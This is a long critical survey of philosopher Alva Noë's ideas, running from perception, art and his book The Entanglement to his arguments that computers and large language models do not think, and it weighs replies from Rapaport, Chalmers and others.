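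In *Varieties of Presence* (2012), Noë extended the idea of access beyond seeing. He argued that presence is something we achieve, and that different skills make different things present. He told Karczmarczyk and colleagues that the food on a menu is available to him if he has money in his pocket, and the meaning of a text is available if he can read. He also said that two people may reach for a cup with the same movement, yet we see one taking a drink and the other putting a clean cup away. He later proposed in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* that concepts and sensorimotor skills are both skills of access.

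This makes the theory more general but less precise. Having money makes a meal available, but the meal doesn't seem to be there in the way the back of a tomato does. Noë had avoided this difficulty with the tomato by saying that seeing requires one particular kind of access, which depends on understanding the effects of movement. As he counts more kinds of access as presence, the word explains less about what experience is like.

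Noë was also beginning to connect experience with art. Jean-Paul Sartre had worried that we change an experience by reflecting on it, since a reader who starts attending to the act of reading stops following the text. Noë answered that describing experience means describing what we do, not observing something private. He thought we already practice this when we watch a play and have to make sense of it as it unfolds. In the same 2011 interview, he said he was writing a book that compared the task of philosophy with that of art.

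### Strange Tools and the work with dancers

*Strange Tools* (2015) is about why people make art, but Noë starts from ordinary tools and habits. In a Flavorwire interview, *Art Is a Tool for Reorganizing Our Lives*, he used the example of a doorknob. We turn one without thinking, but an anthropologist from another planet who knew nothing about human bodies might have to work out what it was for. Tools make sense only against a background of needs and expectations that we normally don't notice. Noë says that tools "organize" us, and that talking, dancing and making pictures do too.

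Noë thinks a work of art is a strange tool, which takes an ordinary practice out of use and so lets us see it. Marcel Duchamp did this literally when he turned a urinal upside down, signed it and presented it as art. In Noë's view, all art does something similar, though usually less obviously. A passport photo shows whose passport it is. A painted portrait may look much like it, but knowing who the sitter was does not settle what the painting means. In *Art and Entanglement in Strange Tools*, Noë (2018) similarly compared dance on a stage to a model apartment, which may be physically identical to a home although nobody lives there.

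Noë traced the idea of a strange tool to a photograph, which he discussed in *Art as Philosophical Practice* (Weschler and Noë, 2015), a conversation recorded while he was finishing the book. He had taken a picture on his phone of a Dürer portrait in a Vienna museum, and the glass also showed his own reflection. His young son later came across the picture and thought it showed George Washington and Martin Luther King Jr. The likenesses were good, but without a caption or a setting the boy could not tell what he was looking at. Noë concluded that art creates this kind of puzzlement on purpose and gives us a chance to learn to see.

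Dancers contributed a different part of the theory. Noë told Flavorwire that he had learned from dance artists that choreography changes the way the rest of us dance. He didn't name them there, but he had been philosopher-in-residence with William Forsythe's company, and he lists the dance artist Nicole Peisl among his collaborators. He discussed both with the writer Lawrence Weschler. Forsythe had remarked that ideas can be "hot", or emotional, which supported Noë's view that art can be intellectual and moving at once. Noë also borrowed the note "SH", for "something happened", which Peisl used after sessions of a hands-on therapy, and applied it to visits to galleries and theaters that had left him more open or awake.

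He also told Weschler about a performance by the choreographer Sarah Michelson in which dancers spun for about ninety minutes. Noë was overwhelmed, while the friend beside him was painfully bored. Noë thought that boredom could be a first step, because someone bored by a work has at least stopped treating it as something to use. This generous view of boredom makes it hard to test his theory that we learn to see a work when it succeeds, because a work that bores us may be one we just haven't learned to see yet.

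Matthen found the central ideas original and important but thought Noë contradicted himself by saying that art has no function and also that we make strange tools "to investigate ourselves", which is a function. This matters because Noë rejects evolutionary explanations of art partly because he thinks art is not useful in the way food is. Matthen suggested that contemplating art could itself have evolutionary value.

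A year after the book came out, the philosophers Noël Carroll, Anne Eaton and Paul Guyer criticized it at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Noë reworked his reply to them into the 2018 essay, in which he wrote that artists need not intend to reveal anything about dancing or pictures, and that their works can be about any subject. He also said that no function settles what a particular artwork is. He could therefore answer Matthen that a practice can be useful even if none of its products has a fixed use. But if he accepts that art as a practice is useful, he can no longer dismiss evolutionary explanations on the ground that it isn't.

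Two collections of shorter pieces followed. In *Infinite Baseball* (2019), Noë argued that baseball is a philosophical game because its followers care about who is responsible for what happens. When a batter reaches base, for instance, a scorer has to decide whether to credit the batter or blame a fielder. Keeping score is therefore a way of thinking about the game as well as recording it. *Learning to Look: Dispatches from the Art World* (2022) is about art and artists.

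### The Entanglement

*Strange Tools* depends on a distinction between "first-order" activities, such as talking and dancing, and the "second-order" arts that put them on display. In the 2018 essay, Noë wrote that his real aim had been to show that this simple opposition is inadequate. He made that the thesis of *The Entanglement* (2023), where he argues that doing something and reflecting on how it is done shape each other and cannot be separated.

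Writing and speech are his clearest example. Writing is distinct from speech, but it lets us think of speech as a series of words, each with a spelling. This affects how we talk and what we think we are doing when we talk, even in the most casual conversation. People who can spell may feel that "pitch" contains a sound that "rich" does not, although the two words rhyme exactly. Noë points out that writing therefore supports speech but also gives us a partly false idea of it.

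Philosophy enters at the same point. When Socrates asks people what courage or justice is, he interrupts an ordinary conversation and makes them examine words they had been using without difficulty. Noë told Flavorwire that Socrates is in effect demanding that they write it down. If trying to define courage makes someone slower to call an act brave, the reflection has become part of how that person talks.

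Pictures affect seeing in a similar way. Noë takes this idea from the art historian Anne Hollander, who observed that people looking in a bedroom mirror crop themselves into a head-and-shoulders portrait. He told Weschler that we model our use of the mirror on pictures we have seen. Pictures set a standard for how we should look, and we dress and pose to meet it.

*Dancer From the Dance* (Noë, 2023), an extract from the book, gives the example of a young girl dancing. She may have watched Taylor Swift videos or danced with her mother. What feels right to her depends on what would look right to other people, so she is already acting on choreographic ideas she did not invent. It would be hard to find any purely natural dancing beneath those ideas.

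The example of pictures fits awkwardly with Noë's earlier work. In 2008 he called the idea that seeing is like having a picture "entirely misguided", and in the dispute over the grand illusion he denied that ordinary people believe it. But if pictures shape how we understand our own seeing, as writing shapes how we understand speech, ordinary people may well have absorbed the idea. Noë can still say that it is false, but he has less reason to say that only theorists hold it.

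One practice can also influence another without being inseparable from it. People spoke for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote, and many languages still have no written form, so writing changed speech without being necessary to it. Noë answers that reflection doesn't depend on a particular invention, because art arises "spontaneously and even necessarily" out of ordinary activities. This is plausible for speech, since people who can't write still correct each other, play with words and ask what someone meant. But the stronger claim of inseparability then rests on these everyday kinds of reflection. The examples of writing, painting and choreography support only the weaker claim that art and philosophy change what we do.

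According to the book's page on his website, Noë concludes in *The Entanglement* that human nature "is not a natural phenomenon", and that neither biology, cognitive science nor AI can fully explain us. He reasons that people change in response to their own descriptions of themselves, so no description can be final. He also argues that culture shapes even the most objective sciences, which he calls "the seepage problem".

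The point about self-description is a good reason to expect theories of human behavior to go out of date, but it doesn't show that science can't study the change. A psychologist could study entanglement scientifically by comparing how readers and nonreaders hear the sounds in a word. Some facts about us also seem fairly stable. Our vision is less sharp at the edges than at the center, no matter how many paintings we have seen. So Noë's statement that we are "the one thing that admits no fixed points of any kind" goes further than his examples support.

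Reviewers have mostly been sympathetic. Luers (2025), reviewing *The Entanglement*, wrote that the book makes a timely case for art education, which he sees as training in attention as well as technique. He also observed that Noë does not explicitly trace the history of the word "entanglement". The physicist Erwin Schrödinger introduced it in 1935 for particles that cannot be fully described separately, and theorists such as Karen Barad have since applied similar ideas to people and things. Noë's argument doesn't depend on the physics, but a comparison with Barad would have helped show how strong a connection he means.

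In a 2024 review of *The Entanglement* for *The Review of Metaphysics*, also titled *The Entanglement*, Bjerregaard-Nielsen made the related complaint that Noë gives too little space to his predecessors. Maurice Merleau-Ponty had analyzed habit and style at length, Jacques Derrida had attacked the idea that writing is secondary to speech, and Friedrich Nietzsche had described human beings as their own creation. The omission of Derrida is the most serious, because he had worked on Noë's main example and argued for a stronger conclusion about it. Philosophers were still responding to the book in 2026, when Miller reviewed it in *Tangles and Knots* for the journal *Analysis*.

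### The 2025 lecture on love

In a Stanford lecture in May 2025, Noë applied these ideas to relationships between people. According to The Stanford Daily, he described love as the work of bringing another person into focus and "accomplishing their presence and our own", and rejected the view that it is a passive emotion or a response to someone's charm or goodness. This is the same idea of presence that his 2012 book applied to objects such as a tomato. He compared love to engaging with a work of art, in which we have to achieve both the object and ourselves.

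He then suggested that "all perceiving is somehow loving", and that the opposite of love is indifference rather than contempt. He called indifference "the basic condition of blindness". If that is right, philosophers are wrong to treat perception as a question of fact and love as a question of value. But people can pay close attention to someone without love, as when a poker player studies an opponent's face for hours to take their money. Noë could reply that the player sees only what is useful for winning, and that love is a commitment to seeing the whole person honestly. That is a reasonable description of love, but it makes love a special way of perceiving rather than part of all perception.

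Noë may not have settled his views on love. Roland Greene, director of the Stanford Humanities Center, told The Stanford Daily that he had wanted to invite Noë "before his ideas about love have hardened".

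## Public essays and the turn to AI

Noë argued much of his case against machine minds in essays for the general public. For several years he wrote a weekly column for 13.7: Cosmos and Culture, a science blog of National Public Radio (NPR). He wrote about machines only occasionally. WNYC, a New York public radio station, lists 39 of his columns from October 2014 to October 2015, and three of them are about AI or robots. Others are about baseball, Rembrandt and the war on drugs. In April 2014 he wrote about the new *RoboCop* film, which he had seen with his Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that AI would fail, and the film has a character named after him.

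### Watson, ants and plants

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system, beat two human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* Noë responded within days in a column, "IBM's Watson: A Hard Case", which Wofford Library's *A Philospher Considers IBM's Watson* (2011) quoted on 18 February. He borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's comparison between philosophers testing ideas and engineers bending and crushing metal to find out how much strain it can take. Noë thought AI researchers were doing philosophy in this sense, because their machines test how far we can stretch the idea of intelligence.

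Noë began with ants, which avoid contamination by carrying their dead out of the nest. Dead ants give off oleic acid, and when experimenters dabbed it on live ants, the others threw them out too. The apparent hygiene was a fixed response to the chemical. Noë thought no further experiment could decide whether the ant is smart or stupid, because intelligence is partly a matter of degree and of interpretation.

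He then argued both sides about Watson. It had answered real questions in ways its designers could only dimly foresee, which looks like thinking. But the intelligence might be the programmers', and Noë doubted that there was any single thing called Watson to credit. It was a network of machines with a name and a voice, handling symbols that meant nothing to it. He also gave Dennett's reply that engineers might build meaning into a machine, just as natural selection built ants to act on good reasons they can't understand. On this view, we may be more like Watson than we imagine.

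Noë admired this theory but thought Watson lacked even an animal's mind. He concluded that it "acts like a plant that talks". Animals hunt, hide and look for mates, so they have to notice where they are and make choices. Watson stayed where it was and passively received whatever came to it.

Later that year Watson beat teams of students from Harvard and MIT. In a second column, Noë (2011) decided that Watson did not have even the mind of a plant, since a plant is at least alive, and compared Watson to a thermostat. Readers and colleagues told him he had been unfair to plants. In *Do Plants Have Minds?*, Noë agreed that plants respond to wind, predators and soil, and that they seem to treat their own roots differently from other plants' roots. But some scientists explained this by saying that plants are, in effect, computers. On their view, plants, which Noë had used as an example of something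 mindless, were intelligent for the same reason as Watson.

Noë rejected that explanation and argued that any account of plant minds should start from the fact that plants are alive. This changed his case against Watson. In February he had objected that Watson could not move around and choose what to do, though a robot might one day do both. By December he was relying on the view, which he shared with Thompson, that life and mind are linked. That objection would still apply to a robot that could move, because moving would not make it alive.

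### Pseudo-intelligence and autonomy

Noë put the point most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence*, a November 2014 column that New Hampshire Public Radio still carries. He wrote that clocks keep time but don't know what time it is, and that we use them to tell the time. Similarly, he argued, people had used Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, and Watson itself had answered no questions and taken part in no contest. He credited an amoeba with more intelligence and autonomy than the most powerful computer, because it seeks food and makes itself. He added that clothing, writing and the abacus had all made people more capable, so Watson's "pseudo-intelligence" was really a human achievement.

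Two months later a fellow columnist took a more open view in NHPR's *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* (2015), arguing that we should not restrict "thinking" to what adult humans do, or to what today's computers do. Noë could agree that thinking is not limited to adult humans, since he had just praised the amoeba, but he did limit it to living things.

Noë was less dismissive in his July 2016 column *Welcome To The Entanglement*, published by NPR Illinois, which discussed a book by Samuel Arbesman on technologies too complicated for anyone to fully understand. "The Entanglement" is computer scientist Danny Hillis's term for the era of such technologies. The term means something different in Noë's later thesis about doing and reflecting. Noë remarked that if people ever built a genuine artificial intelligence, they would not understand how it worked, because it would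 be as messy and as shaped by history and culture as they are.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly fit this description. They learn from an enormous record of human culture, and their builders can't fully explain how they produce their answers. That doesn't make them genuine minds by Noë's standard, because he was describing what a real artificial intelligence would be like, not offering a test for one. But he did discuss one as a possibility in 2016.

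In June 2017, Noë wrote in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* that AI's big problem was autonomy, which machines lacked, rather than intelligence. A self-driving car may be said to intend to avoid an obstacle, he argued, but only because people designed it to. Even the most primitive organism, by contrast, seems to have interests of its own.

### The 2024 letter and the Duquesne symposium

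ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made these arguments topical again. On 18 and 19 April 2024, Noë was the guest at Duquesne University's annual phenomenology symposium in Pittsburgh, titled "Entanglement and Style: Philosophy and the Fantasy of AI". He led seminars on two chapters of *The Entanglement* and gave a public lecture, "Rage Against the Machine: Substitution, Authority, and Resistance". According to the British Society for Phenomenology, the organizers had announced the lecture as "Making Meaning, Finding Style: AI's Challenge". Substitution and resistance became the main ideas of his essay that autumn.

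In 2024 Noë wrote with Thompson again, joined by Mariel Goddu, a philosopher at Stanford. *LLMs don't know anything* replied to a paper which proposed that LLMs may have some knowledge of the world. The three argued that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, but that people use these tools to navigate and calculate. They argued that LLMs are also tools, and that the tasks they perform are ours rather than their own.

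Their second argument was about causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red can predict the next color without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them. They held that prediction alone cannot provide the idea of *making* something happen, which people learn by acting. This was a reasonable objection to a system that only continues text. It is weaker against the AI agents of 2026, which learn the effects of their interventions when they run a program, detect a failure, change a line and run it again. The first argument still applies, because a system that can run experiments might still be only a tool.

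### The argument of "Rage against the machine"

Noë's *Rage against the machine*, published in the online magazine Aeon in October 2024, opens with the claim that computers "don't actually do anything", not even compute. He thinks some scientists believe otherwise because they have too simple a picture of human life, in which skilled people smoothly follow rules. In his view, people are always somewhat disturbed or out of place, as if they had a pebble in their shoe, and without disturbance there would be no goals, language or consciousness.

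Noë traced the simple picture to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing replaced it with a question about a party game in which a man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions from another room. The woman tries to help the interrogator work out who is who, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

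Noë found some wisdom in this. In living with other people, we take it for granted that they have minds, though none of us has ever proved it. Turing expected that people would one day talk about thinking machines just as readily. But Noë thought that two further substitutions in the game were misleading.

One substitution was typed text for speech. Turing said that typing would stop tones of voice from giving the players away. Noë thought it also removed, before the test began, the part of language that a computer can't handle. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, can only work with symbols from a fixed list, using rules that depend only on the symbols' physical form. Typed text meets this requirement, but Noë argued that speech doesn't, because it is "breathy, hot movement" that depends on the speakers' feelings, needs and situation.

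Turing also replaced real human dealings with a game. To a computer scientist, a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but for the players it is also a trial in which they may be humiliated. Noë pointed out that a child in a chess tournament can be anxious enough to feel sick, and claimed that games without at least the possibility of vomiting would not be recognizably human.

Noë uses the piano to illustrate the resistance he thinks computers lack. A piano has about 12,000 parts, and its design determines which notes and harmonies are available. Beginners have to adapt their posture, hands and feet to it, as if turning into player pianos. People can't adapt completely and don't want to. They struggle with the instrument, slap it and shout, and make music out of the struggle. Speakers struggle with language too, asking each other "What do you mean?" and changing the language as they argue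 about it. As he had argued in his 2023 book, doing something and questioning how it is done are entangled. He concluded that computers make moves in our games but "don't have concerns of their own, and they make no new games", so they have nothing to resist with or for.

### Replies to the essay

In *Computers plainly can't think* (2024), the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports posted an excerpt, and several readers complained that they couldn't find the argument. Siddharth Muthukrishnan reconstructed one: human thought is entangled with reflection, computers lack this entanglement, and nothing can think without it. He rejected the last premise because a person absorbed in a well-defined mathematical problem is certainly thinking, even though they aren't asking whether the rules of mathematics are justified. If being able to ask is enough, he argued, LLMs may qualify too, since the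 best ones at the time already noticed badly worded problems and asked for clarification.

Another reader asked why a machine couldn't do the reflecting. Cognitive scientists have computational models of how people monitor and correct themselves. OpenAI had also just released o1, a model that worked through a problem step by step before answering, as is now common.

One defender of Noë replied that reflection was not the main point. A pianist can feel rage at the instrument and shame in front of an audience, but nothing is hard for a machine in that way. On this view, a machine can't want to win at chess or to eat, because it has no life in which either would matter. This is the most convincing reading of the essay. It also answers Shane Wilkins's question about shellfish. A shellfish presumably doesn't reflect on what it is doing, but it has needs, so it can have the kind of simple mind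 Noë had granted the amoeba.

### Which premises are empirical?

Taken literally, Noë's claim that "they make no new games" was already false when he wrote it. In 2007 a program called Ludi, written by Cameron Browne, invented the board game Yavalath, which a publisher later sold. Noë could fairly answer that Browne wanted a new game and Ludi didn't, but then his claim would no longer be about what machines produce.

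His claim about speech has a similar weakness. A digital phone call turns speech into a stream of numbers, and two people can still joke, flirt and misunderstand each other over it. Current AI systems accept speech in this form and answer aloud. The numbers leave out much of the speakers' situation, but a person on the other end of the call lacks that information too.

"To think is to resist", from the essay's subtitle, is closer to a definition than to a claim that observed behavior could disprove. Chatbots refuse requests and dispute instructions, but Noë would not count this as resistance, because developers trained them to do it and nothing is at stake for them. His argument depends on the premise that computers have no concerns. He defended that premise mostly in the earlier columns, where he argued that concerns come from being alive, and the essay offers little to persuade readers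 who don't already accept that.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain that critics often call LLMs "just" predictors of the next word without saying which essential capacity is missing. Noë does better by naming one, but he still has to show that thinking requires it.

### Who is doing the work?

In late 2026, AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These systems choose their own intermediate steps, detect mistakes and change their approach. This makes Noë's comparison of AI to clocks and abacuses harder to accept. Someone who uses an abacus knows how to do the sum, but when an AI system finds a proof, the people who asked for it and the engineers who built the system may have had no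 idea how the proof would work.

Noë can still say that people proved the theorem by using AI, since they posed the problem and cared about the answer. *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, an essay in Daily Philosophy, agrees with him, arguing that AI always depends on our instructions because it has no need of its own to make it act. But a company that hires a mathematician also sets the problem and wants the answer, and nobody would say that its managers found the proof. The difference must be that the mathematician is someone with concerns and the AI system is not. Since that premise is in dispute, even spectacular results can't settle the matter by themselves. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) similarly traces disputes about LLMs to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

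The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position in between. In a lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he holds that AI systems act effectively and solve problems without any understanding or intention. He can therefore agree with Noë that they don't think and still maintain that they do something. This describes current agents more naturally than Noë's view does, though it uses "act" in a weaker sense than Noë would accept.

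### Rapaport and Chalmers

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defends the substitution that Noë attacks, though he does not mention Noë. He argues that Turing was asking how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, and never meant to say what intelligence is. Rapaport thinks Turing's question matters more, because millions of people already trust what LLMs tell them, and whether that trust is wise does not depend on whether the machines "really" think.

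Rapaport also rejects the idea that a simple mechanism rules out a mind. If someone asks what he is doing, "firing neurons" is a true answer, but so is "writing an essay". In the same way, a machine might be doing something more interesting by predicting the next word. He doesn't think LLMs are intelligent yet, and lists 18 abilities that intelligence may require, many of which he says they lack. Agents can now do some of these, such as making and carrying out plans. He thinks AI can fail permanently only if some essential part of cognition can't be computed, and nobody has shown that. Noë would say that caring is such a part, though he has not tried to prove it.

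Rapaport is right that people can misplace their trust in a machine whether or not it thinks, but some moral questions depend on what the machine is. If it has concerns of its own, people might be able to wrong it, and their reactions to it would not settle whether they had.

David Chalmers took up this question at Berkeley on 7 May 2026, in a lecture sponsored by Noë's department. He said that LLMs probably lack consciousness but are "quasi-agents", not merely passive tools, according to the summary in Berkeley Talks' *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* (2026). According to an abstract from Bay Area Science, they also have "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Roughly, this means we can make sense of their behavior by treating them as believing and wanting things, whether or not they really do.

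Chalmers also proposed an answer to a problem Noë had raised about Watson in 2011. A modern LLM runs on many computers at once, so it is hard to say what a user is talking to. Chalmers proposed that the user is talking to a virtual entity that exists only as long as a particular conversation and its memory. He then asked whether such short-lived selves deserve any moral consideration.

Noë and Chalmers may disagree less than they seem to. Goddu, Noë and Thompson had called ChatGPT a "pretend subject" and granted that its makers had designed it to seem like a real one. Noë could accept that people get good predictions by treating it as an agent, but he would deny that this makes it an agent, or even a "quasi" one. Chalmers thinks that a system whose behavior is so consistently directed at goals is already more than a map or an abacus.

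### Noë on the risks of AI

Noë has written about the dangers of AI only in passing. In the 2014 column he said he would start worrying about the "singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves, when IBM built a machine with the agency and awareness of an amoeba. In January 2015, Noë (2015) wrote that if machines smarter than people did arrive, we would have to convince them that we matter, and he called it "a scary prospect" that we might fail. He hoped that they might also be more reasonable than us.

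That July he wrote about a robot that had crushed a man at a Volkswagen plant. In WJCT's *Our Robot Servants*, he argued that robots, like cranes and jackhammers, are dangerous because they are heavy and dumb, not because they might take over the world.

His fullest discussion is in the 2017 column, where he took up Dennett's warning that the real danger is our dependence on machines. Mechanics already rely on diagnostic computers, and drivers may forget how to drive. If the electricity grid failed, people would be back in the 19th century without the skills that made life possible then. Noë thought this fear was realistic, but added that people have always depended on technology, so a collapse would mean "radical reorganization" more than doom. He saw something new in how closely everything is connected, since someone might delete every online library at once, whereas the fire at Alexandria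 destroyed only one library.

In the Aeon essay he mentions AI's "promise and dangers" and its use in warfare, but doesn't say what the dangers are. He also doesn't consider, there or in the 2014 and 2017 columns, whether a machine with no concerns could do great harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. His argument that machines want nothing is no reassurance, because a chess program beats us without wanting to win. His own example of the factory robot also suggests that a machine can be dangerous without a mind, and a more capable machine could do more damage.

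A July 2025 biography in Mind & Life Europe's *Arts & Enaction Instalment #2* still listed AI among the subjects Noë was writing about, but he does not appear to have published another essay on it by early December 2026.
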